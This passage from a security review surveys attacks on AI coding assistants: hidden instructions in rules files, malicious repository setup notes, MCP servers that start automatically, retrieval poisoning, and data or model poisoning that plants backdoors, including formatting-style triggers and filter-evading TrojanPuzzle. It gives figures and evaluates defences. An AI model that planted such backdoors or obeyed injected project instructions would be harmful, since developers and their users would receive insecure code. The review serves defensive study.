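PromSec's unit-test results fell the most, although its CodeQL score rose slightly. The share of its programs that didn't work at all rose from 60% to 71% with inverted comments and to 76% with student-style questions. SafeCoder did poorly with the student-style questions partly because it produced output for only 46% of the expected files, down from 73%.

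Tessa and colleagues' headline result is higher, at roughly 3% to 17% under attack. It uses a "consensus" score meant to count only code that passes every analyser and the unit tests. Yet each consensus score is higher than the matching unit-test score, which can't happen if the code had to pass both. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus scores are almost identical to the scores from GPT-4o's verdicts alone. The unit-test figures are therefore safer to use.

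Even those provide little evidence about current assistants, because the models were old and weak. On HumanEval, a common set of programming problems, the SVEN models solved between 6% and 17% on the first try, and SafeCoder's solved 36%. Many of their programs would have failed the tests regardless of how good the security method was.

An inverted comment is a request for insecure code, so a model that writes such code is following instructions, and the user has a complaint only if someone else wrote the comment. The student-style questions are more worrying because they contain no request for anything unsafe.

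Another result suggests that rewording disturbs the security method more than it pushes the model towards insecure code. For testing, SVEN also includes a prefix that steers the model towards insecure code. With that prefix, inverted comments raised the rate of secure output from 35.2% to 46.3%.

### Planting code for retrieval

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of code for snippets related to the task and add the best matches to the prompt. An attacker who can add to the collection doesn't need to touch the user's files or request, but the planted snippet has to rank high enough for the assistant to retrieve it and then affect what the model writes. Wang and colleagues' renaming attack on code search, described in the previous section, deals with the ranking problem.

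*DRAINCODE* deals mostly with the second, and its attack aims to increase computation rather than make the code incorrect. A model writes one token at a time until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Roughly, if the chance of stopping were 1 in 100 at every step, the average output would be 100 tokens long. Lowering the chance to 1 in 300 would triple the average length and require more computation.

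The attacker in this study can't see users' requests or access the retrieval system, but has the parameters of the open model that the system uses. The attacker poisons a collection of code and publishes it where other people might download it. For each snippet *c*, a language model first guesses the kind of unfinished code *u′* that a user might be writing when the assistant retrieves *c*. The attack then looks for a short piece of text *s* to insert into the snippet:

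*s*\* = the *s* that maximises the number of tokens the model writes, given *c*, *s* and *u′*

Like DAMP, the attack uses gradients to choose replacements for individual tokens. One part of its loss function makes the end token less likely, and another penalises changes to the model's other predictions so that the code still works. In *DRAINCODE*'s example, the model completes the requested function correctly, then adds functions that the program never calls.

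The attack increased the time to produce an answer by up to 85% and energy use by up to 49%, while functional accuracy stayed between 95% and 99%. *DRAINCODE* reports output length inconsistently, as about three times normal in some places and up to ten times in another. The attack also worked on models whose parameters the attacker didn't have, and the automated filters in the study didn't stop it.

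A person might detect the attack better than the filters do. The inserted text in the published example is a comment full of gibberish, and a user would probably wonder why the assistant had written several extra functions. A provider can also limit the damage by lowering the maximum length of an answer. The attack would matter most in a large automated system, where nobody reads each answer and someone pays for every token.

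Earlier retrieval attacks that *DRAINCODE* cites, such as PoisonedRAG, aimed to change the answer's content. The same approach could in principle make an assistant copy an insecure example into a user's program, but the energy figures can't show how often that would work, because making a model write too much is a different task from making it write a particular flaw.

### Instructions in project files

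In indirect prompt injection, an attacker must put instructions in something the assistant reads, and rules files are a convenient place. Development teams use these files to tell an assistant which coding style or libraries to use, so the assistant is supposed to obey them. Developers often copy rules files from public collections.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that researchers at the security company Pillar Security called the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker controls one text file, which looks to a person like ordinary coding advice but also contains instructions in invisible characters that a model can read. The attack doesn't involve training, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense of a behavior planted in a model's parameters. A link title in the article's own reference list contains hidden characters of this kind, which spell out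 an instruction to any AI that reads it.

The researchers added such a file to a project and asked the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. The page it wrote loaded a script from a site that the attacker controlled. The agent's reply to the user didn't mention the script. The researchers demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot. A poisoned rules file affects every later session in the project and often survives when someone copies the project to start a new one. The researchers gave no success rate, so their demonstrations show that the attack could work on both products but not how reliably.

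Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on February 26, 2025. On March 6, Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept to this position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub gave a similar answer on March 12, saying that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

The companies had a point, since the script was a visible line in the finished page and a careful reviewer could have caught it. But the user couldn't see the instruction that caused it, and the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where developers review proposed changes. A link to an unknown site is fairly easy to notice, but Karliner suggests the same method could make an assistant choose a weak encryption algorithm or write a subtly broken login check, and many users wouldn't recognise either.

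GitHub later added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden text. Its May 1, 2025 announcement advised readers to open such files in an editor that displays the hidden characters (GitHub, 2025). Developers who download a project without first viewing its files on github.com won't see the warning.

An attack through project files can work without hidden text. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, described a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's program that pays researchers to find security problems in AI systems. They prepared a project whose files all looked routine and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running. Claude Code followed the setup notes, ran into an error and tried the fix that the error message recommended. The fix started a script that fetched a command from outside the project and ran it, which gave the attacker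 remote control of the computer with all the developer's permissions.

The project itself contained no malicious code, so a reviewer or scanner that looked only at its files would have found little. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give a success rate.

In this case, it is less clear that the model did anything wrong. The Rules File Backdoor made an assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Here the user asked the agent to set up the project, and following the setup notes is the normal way to do that. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the computer. The model could have been more cautious about a script that runs whatever it downloads, but training it to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's wishes would not have helped, because the notes appeared to match what the user had asked for.

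Other products have had similar problems. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a series of reports from August 2025 by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In one, Rehberger found that Devin, a coding agent that works largely on its own, had no protection against injected text that made it run an attacker's commands.

### Flaws in the tool

Some attacks on coding assistants exploit weaknesses in the surrounding software and would succeed even if the model never followed an injected instruction. Others require both a software weakness and a model that follows the instruction. For example, text could trick the Amp coding agent into editing its own settings to let it run new commands, according to another of the August 2025 reports. A more careful model might have refused to make the edit, and a safer tool would have blocked it. The report describes the flaw as fixed.

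Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that doesn't need the model. Coding agents can use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to helper programs, known as MCP servers, that add abilities such as searching a database. A project can name the servers it uses in its configuration files and approve them in advance. When a developer opens the project, the agent asks whether to trust the folder. If the developer presses Enter, the servers start, with access to everything the developer can access.

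An attacker can therefore name a malicious program as a server. In the main version of the attack, the program runs before the model processes anything. Adversa AI found this behavior in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and in all four the default answer to the question was yes. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name and Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't mention them.

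Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It holds that a user who agrees to trust a folder has agreed to everything in the project's configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can set the boundary there, but argues that users can't knowingly agree to something that isn't mentioned in the trust prompt. An earlier version of Claude Code warned about MCP servers and let users trust a project without starting its servers.

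Adversa AI's best evidence is how Claude Code handles a different setting, which lets the model use its built-in tools without asking permission. If a project tries to turn that setting on, Claude Code shows a separate red warning, and the default answer is no. An MCP server can do at least as much damage, and it can act without any decision by the model.

The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 had even less to do with the model. The extension, an add-on for a code editor, normally gives developers access to Claude Code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, someone put a modified copy in Cursor's extension marketplace on October 29, and it stayed there for about 11 hours. Anthropic did not make the modified copy, which affected at most 5,000 users.

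Calum Hall reported the discovery for the security company Phorion in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026). The added code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the user didn't have to type anything to the assistant.

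Errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights prevented remote logins on most of the computers, but the code still sent the attacker information about them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks, and that an attacker had obtained. This was ordinary malware in a product that contains an AI model, and the same method would have worked with an extension that changes the editor's colors.

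### How well do the defenses work?

Limiting an assistant's permissions can protect the user even if nobody recognises the attack. An agent that can't connect to the internet can't download an attacker's script, however convincing the setup notes are.

Adversa AI recommends defending against TrustFall with a settings file that a company or developer installs outside any project. Projects can't override this file, and it can block MCP servers that they try to start. Adversa AI says this stops the whole attack on that computer. That claim follows from the order in which Claude Code applies its settings rather than from a trial with real users.

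Restrictions on individual commands seem less dependable. Adversa AI reports that filters in open-source coding agents can fail because the text they check may differ from the command the computer runs.

Limiting an assistant's permissions also does little to prevent insecure code. An assistant has to be able to edit files to be useful, so an attacker may still get it to write a flaw into a file it is allowed to change. The attacks Tessa and colleagues tested needed no permissions beyond writing code.

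A coding assistant can put labels around the contents of files and web pages to mark them as untrusted, and tell the model to treat them as information, not instructions. The labels may make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but this defense still depends on the model interpreting them correctly every time.

SVEN gives some indirect evidence that this is hard. Its prefix is also a signal placed alongside the rest of the prompt, and changing the comments weakened the prefix's effect. SVEN used an older model and a different kind of signal, so the result can't show how well labels work in a current assistant. Labels would also do little against the 0DIN attack, because the user wanted the agent to follow the project's instructions.

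Human approval should catch some attacks that get past the other defenses, but people can only judge what the tool shows them. In the 0DIN demonstration, the recommended command looked like a normal setup step, and the terminal displayed two bland messages while the attacker took control. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything they download. Adversa AI wants tools to ask separately about MCP servers, with "no" as the default. Both changes would inform users better, but a developer who sees such questions many times a day may still approve them without reading.

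Many companies use servers that automatically check each proposed change to a program. When Claude Code runs on such a server, nobody is there to answer the question about trusting the folder, so it skips the question. A stranger could then start a malicious program just by proposing a change. Adversa AI advises companies to run the agent only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and to keep passwords and keys off those servers.

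Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default in 2026, approves many actions without asking the user. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports Rehberger's claim that an attack he found gets past auto mode 80% of the time. That figure applies to a single attack built to beat auto mode, not to attacks in general.

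## How does poisoned training data teach a model to write insecure code?

An attacker who changes the model itself can affect everyone who uses it, whereas instructions hidden in a rules file affect only the people who have that file in their project. Changing the model also leaves no hidden text for users to find.

An attacker can slip altered examples into someone else's training data (data poisoning) or train a model to write insecure code and then distribute that model (model poisoning). Both attacks exploit how completion models learn.

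### What training rewards

A completion model takes the code written so far, the context *x*, and gives a probability to each possible continuation. During training, the right answer *y* is whatever came next in the original file, and the loss is

*L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) = −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

The loss is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to the continuation in the training data, and it rises as that probability, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, falls. The loss doesn't depend on whether the code is safe, so if many training files use an insecure setting in a certain context, the model lowers its loss by assigning that setting a higher probability there.

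Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, describe poisoned training data as a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. If the poisoned share is ε, training tries to minimise

(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on poisoned examples)

The second term can matter even when ε is 0.01 or less, because most of the clean examples have nothing to do with the choice that the attacker wants to influence. Suppose that 200 files out of a million choose an encryption mode, and 10 of the 200 choose an insecure one. The loss on those choices is lowest if the model gives the insecure mode a probability of 10/200, or 5%. If an attacker adds 800 files that all choose the insecure mode, 810 out of 1,000 now do, and the loss is lowest at 81%. The attacker's files make up less than 0.1% of the data.

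More generally, if *n* clean examples share a context, *b* of them have the insecure continuation and the attacker adds *m* more, the probability that minimises the loss is

(*b* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

In a context that the attacker's files don't contain, *m* is zero, so the best probability is still *b*/*n*. A poisoned model can therefore behave normally in almost every context, and a test of its overall accuracy will probably miss the change.

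This is a simplification, because a real model doesn't keep a separate count for every context. It uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns in one context carries over to similar ones. The attacker needs this, since the victim's code will never match the poisoned files exactly. But the change can also spread to code the attacker would rather leave alone.

The attacker can choose how narrow the context for the insecure suggestions should be. If the context is any code that sets up encryption, the poisoned model will suggest insecure code to everyone who writes such code. If the context also includes something rare, such as a particular comment, the model suggests insecure code only when that rare element is present, which makes the element a backdoor trigger. A narrow trigger makes the behavior harder to find by testing but reaches fewer victims.

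### Suggesting weak encryption

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tried to make completion models recommend weak encryption. A programmer who uses the common AES cipher has to choose a mode, which determines how the cipher handles data longer than one block. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption, which can reveal patterns in the data. CBC mode avoids this by combining each block with the one before it. The two modes differ by one short name in the code, and a programmer who knows little about encryption could easily accept either.

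They also tried to make the models suggest SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and suggest too few iterations of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key. Fewer iterations make the password easier to guess.

Schuster and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and their own version of Pythia, an older kind of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories. Only about 2% of the repositories (roughly 56) contained code that chose an AES mode. Most of the attacks used 800 insecure examples, which would probably have outnumbered the real examples.

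For data poisoning, researchers mixed the attacker's files into the training set and trained the model from scratch. For model poisoning, they took a finished model and trained it further on the attacker's files alone. A company may be less likely to notice model poisoning, because programmers usually review changes to code but rarely keep a history of changes to a model's parameters.

The table shows how often GPT-2's first suggestion was the insecure choice after the attack. Before the attack, the rate was below 4% in every case.

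| Insecure choice | Type of poisoning | Attack on all projects | Attack on one project: that project | Attack on one project: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | Model | 100% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| ECB mode | Data | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | Model | 93.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| SSLv3 | Data | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few iterations | Model | 100% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Too few iterations | Data | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

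Pythia was harder to poison into suggesting ECB mode than SSLv3. In the attacks on all projects, ECB almost never became its first suggestion, though it usually appeared among the top five. SSLv3 came first 92.7% of the time after model poisoning and 39.5% after data poisoning. ECB came first more often, in 27.3% of cases, when model poisoning targeted one project.

Data poisoning hardly changed overall accuracy. The clean GPT-2 model had the right answer among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the data-poisoned versions scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. But the data-poisoned models were less accurate on other names in the targeted libraries. Their first suggestion was right 29% of the time for the secure-connection library, down from 41%, and 50% of the time for the AES library, down from 60%.

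### Aiming at one project

Files in one project often share text that is rare elsewhere, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module. To attack a single project, Schuster and colleagues added training examples that paired this text with the insecure choice, and examples of the secure choice without the text. The model could then lower its loss on both sets by using the text to determine which choice to predict.

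The secure examples had the side effect of making the model less likely to suggest ECB, an insecure encryption mode, outside the chosen project. In one case study, the model-poisoned GPT-2 recommended ECB to the chosen project with a probability of 100%, up from 3.8%. For files outside the project, the average probability fell from about 5% to below 1%. A person who tested the model on ordinary code might therefore conclude that it gave unusually good advice about encryption.

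Data poisoning was less precise than model poisoning. In 22% to 25% of files from other projects, the insecure suggestion also ranked first (see table). One likely reason is that GPT-2 trained less on the attacker's files. It made five passes over those files alone during model poisoning, but only one pass over the mixed data during data poisoning. It may have learned that ECB was now common before it learned which files ECB belonged in.

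These results may also slightly overstate how well the attack works, because Schuster and colleagues looked for identifying text in the same files they later used to test it. A real attacker would have to use older versions of a project's files and hope that new files contained the same text.

### Backdoors in models that name or find code

With tasks other than completion, the attacker may have to put a trigger into the input, as with an adversarial example.

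Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested this on models that read a function and predict its name. Their trigger was a small piece of code that never runs. They write *t*(*x*) for the program *x* with the trigger added and *r*(*y*) for the answer that the attacker wants instead of the right answer *y*. The success rate is then

Pr[*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*)]

In one study, researchers poisoned 1% of the training data so that every function containing a trigger snippet of code had the same wrong name. Across two kinds of model, with Java and Python data, the trigger then produced that name between 93.6% and 99.9% of the time. The models' F1 scores on clean code changed by at most 1.1 points. Triggers drawn at random from a family of similar snippets worked nearly as well as one fixed snippet, so the models had learned something more general than a string of characters.

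The attack was much weaker when the wrong answer depended on the model's normal prediction. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried to make the models add one word before the name they would otherwise have predicted. With 5% of the data poisoned, this worked between 18% and 29% of the time. At 10%, it worked on up to 70% of Java functions but fewer than 20% of Python functions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer can ignore the rest of the program once it detects the trigger, but in this attack it also had to work out a name.

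Nguyen and colleagues also fooled models by adding code that never runs, but for each program their method had to search for code that would work. With a backdoor, the attacker does that work during the training stage and can then use the same trigger on almost any program without querying the model. This could help a malware writer get a detector to classify their code as safe.

Researchers have applied the same idea to code search. A search model learns from descriptions paired with code, so a poisoner can try to teach it that code with a certain feature is a good match for certain queries. Wan and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), as did Sun, Chen and colleagues in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023). *BadCS* (2023) also studies backdoors in code search. Poisoning changes the search model itself, unlike the renaming attack by Wang and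 colleagues described earlier, which changes a snippet to suit the model.

### Leaving the flaw out of the training data

Poisoned files like those of Schuster and colleagues contain the insecure code in plain view, so a developer could run a static analyser over the training data and delete every file with a known flaw. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence on one version of the attack, and a single existing rule found all the poisoned files.

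Two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, are designed to evade filters that use static analysis to find insecure code in training data. Covert keeps the whole insecure example but puts it in parts of a file that static analysers usually skip. TrojanPuzzle never includes the complete insecure code in the training data. Its examples omit a word of that code and teach the model to copy a word from earlier in the file into that position. Programmers' own files often contain the missing word, so the model can complete the insecure code when it writes a suggestion.

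Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model family from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned. They repeated the experiment for four types of flaw and also tested a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the model's suggestions contained the intended flaw.

| Attack | 10 suggestions per prompt | 50 suggestions per prompt | Larger model, 10 suggestions per prompt |
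|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain view | 41.9% | 56.9% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 18.5% |

These rates look high because they count a prompt if any of ten suggestions contains the flaw. If each suggestion independently had only a 5% chance of containing it, 40% of prompts would still produce at least one bad suggestion in ten. A programmer who sees a single suggestion faces a much lower risk. Even before poisoning, the model produced these flaws on an average of about 4% of prompts with ten suggestions, so TrojanPuzzle accounts for the remaining 16 or so percentage points.

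All three attacks succeeded least often with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a web page. Aghakhani and colleagues think this is because the insecure function call was so rare. It appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected, compared with 504 times for the call in their test of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to share. The number of secure examples may also have mattered. In the part of the data that supplied the poisoned examples, 1,345 files used the secure call for web pages, while only 88 used the one for sharing files. A larger *n* in the formula above means that the attacker's examples have more to outweigh.

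Further training on the same poisoned data weakened the attack, a result that fits the formula less well. In the path-traversal test, the three attacks succeeded on between 52.5% and 77.5% of prompts after two passes over the data, but on only 17.5% to 50% after ten. More training should bring the model closer to the probabilities that minimise the loss, so the attack should have become stronger or at least stayed the same. The model may have come to associate the insecure code with the exact files it had seen, which would make it less likely to write that code in new ones.

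TrojanPuzzle also works only if the victim's file contains the missing word. The word appeared in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, but only 37% of those for SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run unintended database commands. Another attack, CodeBreaker, used a large language model to disguise the flaws themselves.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks don't require the model to distinguish between users. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) poisoned models that turn English descriptions into Python code. A clean training example pairs a description *x* with safe code *y* that matches it. The attacker keeps *x* but replaces *y* with code that does the same job insecurely. For example, the new code might open an encrypted connection as requested but skip the check of the server's identity.

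A trigger-free attack adds no phrase for a filter to find, and the poisoned example is still a reasonable answer to its description. After training, anyone who asks for something similar may receive the insecure version. This closely resembles the attack that Schuster and colleagues ran against all projects, where the "trigger" was any code that chose an encryption mode. A trigger-free attack can reach more people than a hidden backdoor, but it is easier to discover because a tester who asks the model for an encrypted connection will see the flaw without having to guess a secret phrase.

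Cotroneo and colleagues covered 24 types of flaw and tested three models, two pre-trained and one trained from scratch. All three wrote vulnerable code when less than 3% of the training data was poisoned, and the attack became more successful as the share rose to about 6%. For the pre-trained models, the attack made no statistically significant difference to how often the code was correct.

Cotroneo and colleagues found that the type of flaw made no difference to the attack's success, but they compared three broad groups of flaws. A hard flaw and an easy one in the same group could cancel each other out. Their result therefore doesn't rule out large differences between individual flaws, and it may be compatible with the trouble that Aghakhani and colleagues had with cross-site scripting.

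### Formatting as a trigger

These data-poisoning results date from 2020 to 2024, and the models were small by current standards. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison with Style* that a backdoor can also work in much larger models, but they used model poisoning and had full control of the training.

In the attack by Tran and colleagues, the trigger is the way a developer formats code. Python programmers often use a formatter, a program that automatically adjusts things like indentation and line length without changing what the code does. Different formatters follow different rules, so the result has a recognisable style. Of the popular Python projects the researchers examined, 68% required contributors to follow such a style.

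A coding assistant normally includes the developer's existing code in the prompt, so the developer supplies the trigger without knowing it. Nobody has to tamper with the prompt, and a search for suspicious words would find nothing. The attacker trains the model to make this sum as large as possible:

Pr(flaw | prompt has the trigger style) + Pr(no flaw | prompt doesn't have it)

A model that never writes the flaw scores 1, and a perfect backdoor scores 2.

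Tran and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model that led one coding leaderboard in May 2025. Because ordinary models are not very sensitive to formatting, the team first trained it to recognise common styles and then to write insecure code. When they combined the two steps on a smaller model, its behaviour barely changed. This suggests that a formatting trigger would be hard to plant for someone who could only contribute files to another developer's training data.

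They made a separate poisoned model for each of five entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The main trigger was the style of the code formatter Yapf. The table shows how often the static analyser CodeQL found the intended flaw after the model filled in a missing function. "Related" code does the kind of work in which the flaw might occur.

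| Flaw | Trigger, generated test code | Trigger, related real code | Trigger, random real code | No trigger, related real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 9.5% |
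| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The original model wrote these flaws at most 4.2% of the time on related real code in the trigger style. For CWE-20 (improper input validation), the poisoned model scored about 1.85 on the attacker's sum, versus 1 for the original.

Tran and colleagues' headline figure of 95% comes from the first column, where another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder generated the test code in much the same way as the training code. The figures for related real code are a better guide to what a developer would experience. Even these figures show only whether CodeQL found the flaw, so a completion could count as a success without doing what the programmer wanted. This makes the 83.2% for cross-site scripting in random code suspicious, because many random scripts have nothing to do with web pages. A developer might notice if the assistant kept adding web code to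 them.

The prompts without the trigger contained unformatted code, so the last column doesn't measure how often the flaw would appear for a developer who used a different formatter. Code from another formatter would be a harder test of whether the model recognises one particular style.

A fixed phrase was a weaker trigger than a formatting style. Tran and colleagues compared their formatting-based attack with a phrase-based one modeled on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. On random real code, the phrase produced CWE-20 flaws 7.2% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the formatting style. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to formatting running through the whole file, which gives the model more evidence that the trigger is there.

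The attack also worked on other models. Its success rate on generated test code ranged from 71.7% to 95.4% across the five flaws for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The attack was less reliable on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the rate ranged from 27.5% to 82.5%.

The poisoning made the model somewhat worse at ordinary coding. Tran and colleagues give the loss as less than 5% in one place and less than 6% in another, but some of their detailed results show larger losses. On HumanEval, the original model solved 85.4% of problems on the first try, and the poisoned ones solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. The CWE-20 model lost 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP. Someone who compared it with the original would notice the drop, but the drop alone wouldn't prove poisoning, because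 further training often reduces a model's accuracy.

### Defenses against the style trigger

Asking for secure code barely changed how often the attack succeeded. Tran and colleagues added instructions such as validating inputs and avoiding known flaws, and none of the five success rates changed by more than half a percentage point. SVEN, the learned prefix described earlier, lowered the success rate to about 20%, but mostly by making the model worse at writing working code, as the share that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

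They tested two defenses on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, poisoned in the same way. One trains the model further on about 8,000 secure scripts. The other, BEEAR, looks for the internal changes that a trigger might cause and trains the model to behave safely despite them. Training on secure scripts cut the attack's success rate for SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2%, and BEEAR cut it to 57.8%. Neither defense brought the rate for any of the other four flaws below 80%.

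Training on secure code in all five common styles reduced CWE-20 flaws from 97.6% to 88.6% when the trigger was present, but raised them from 2.8% to 20.5% when it was absent. The training seems to have weakened the link between the trigger and the flaw more than it removed the flaw.

Changing a few of the formatter's settings had a limited effect, and an attacker could prepare for that. Converting all code to a completely different style before the model sees it might work better, since the attack depends on the model recognising one style.

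CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, found about three quarters of the command-injection flaws but none of the flaws in three other categories. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack hides well. But CodeShield did equally badly on flaws that the model wrote without the trigger, so it probably can't recognise those types of flaw, whatever their source. A team that ran the same CodeQL checks on its finished code, however, would catch every successful attack in the table, because an attack counts as successful only if CodeQL finds the flaw.

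The attacker also has to persuade developers to use the altered model. In Tran and colleagues' scenario, the attacker uploads it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and advertises it as a secure model that follows the user's coding style. A victim has to choose that model over better-known ones, connect it to an editor, use the right formatter, work on code where the flaw can occur, and accept the suggestion. The experiments measured how often the model writes the flaw once the earlier steps have happened, but not how many developers would get that far.

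## How much poisoned data is needed, and could it reach a real model?

Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 160 of 80,000 files, or 0.2%. To attack a model trained on a hundred times more code, an attacker would need 16,000 poisoned files if the share has to stay the same, but only 160 if the count does.

### Shares and counts

Suppose an attack succeeds with 20 poisoned files in a dataset with 80,000 clean ones, a poisoned share of 0.025%. Among eight million clean files, the same 20 make up 0.00025%. The attacker would then need 2,000 files if success depends on the share, but still only 20 if it depends on the count.

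Early studies reported poisoned data as a share of the training set, and the shares were large. According to Yang and colleagues, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi poisoned up to 20% of the data, and Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% to 12%. Even the 5% that the survey treats as realistic is far too high for a large model, because 5% of a 260-billion-token training set is 13 billion tokens, or several million documents.

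The formula from the previous section, (*b* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of poisoned files, suggests that the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the kind of attack. In the encryption example, 800 poisoned files against 200 clean ones gave a probability of 81%. If the whole dataset grows a hundredfold, there are 20,000 clean files that choose an encryption mode, 1,000 of them insecure, and the same 800 poisoned files bring the probability to only about 9%. The attacker would need 80,000 to get back to 81%, because this attack depends on the share of files that are poisoned rather than their number.

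A backdoor can instead use a rare trigger that never appears in clean data. Then *n* and *b*, which count only clean examples, are zero however large the dataset gets, and the formula gives *m*/*m*, or 100%. A single poisoned file still isn't enough, even though the formula gives 100% for it, because the trigger has to appear in training often enough for the model to learn what follows it. That sets a minimum number of poisoned examples, which more clean data doesn't obviously change.

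### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest-scale test of this. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained general language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models generally got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the bigger models also saw far more clean text. Some of the smaller models got half or double that ratio.

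The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. Each document contained some ordinary prose, the trigger and then random tokens. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all, and measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is how hard the text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

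With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

Two more experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's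 public service.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same while the developer collects data from more places. Their experiments are weak evidence that this holds for code models, because all the planted behaviours were simpler than writing insecure code. A model can produce gibberish without understanding the prompt, but a flaw that is useful to an attacker has to fit the surrounding program. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Every attack also used a trigger, so the result is weak evidence about the trigger-free poisoning that Cotroneo and colleagues studied, where, judging by the formula, clean examples do seem to reduce the effect of poisoned ones. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model.

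### Counts in code models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who attacked code search, had already found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor guide to how much an attack needs. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, they fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarise Java functions. The trigger was an added line that didn't affect the program, and it was meant to make the model give one fixed, reassuring sentence instead of the real summary. This could mislead a reviewer who relies on the summary to judge a proposed change.

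By default, the researchers used 10,000 training examples and updated the model after each one. They then changed one factor at a time.

| Factor | Effect on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
| Share poisoned | Rose from zero to above 80% between 0.03% and 0.09%, which is a difference of six functions, in all but one combination of model and trigger |
| Type of trigger | Highest for an identical line, lower for a line that varied by rule, lowest for a line that a language model wrote afresh each time |
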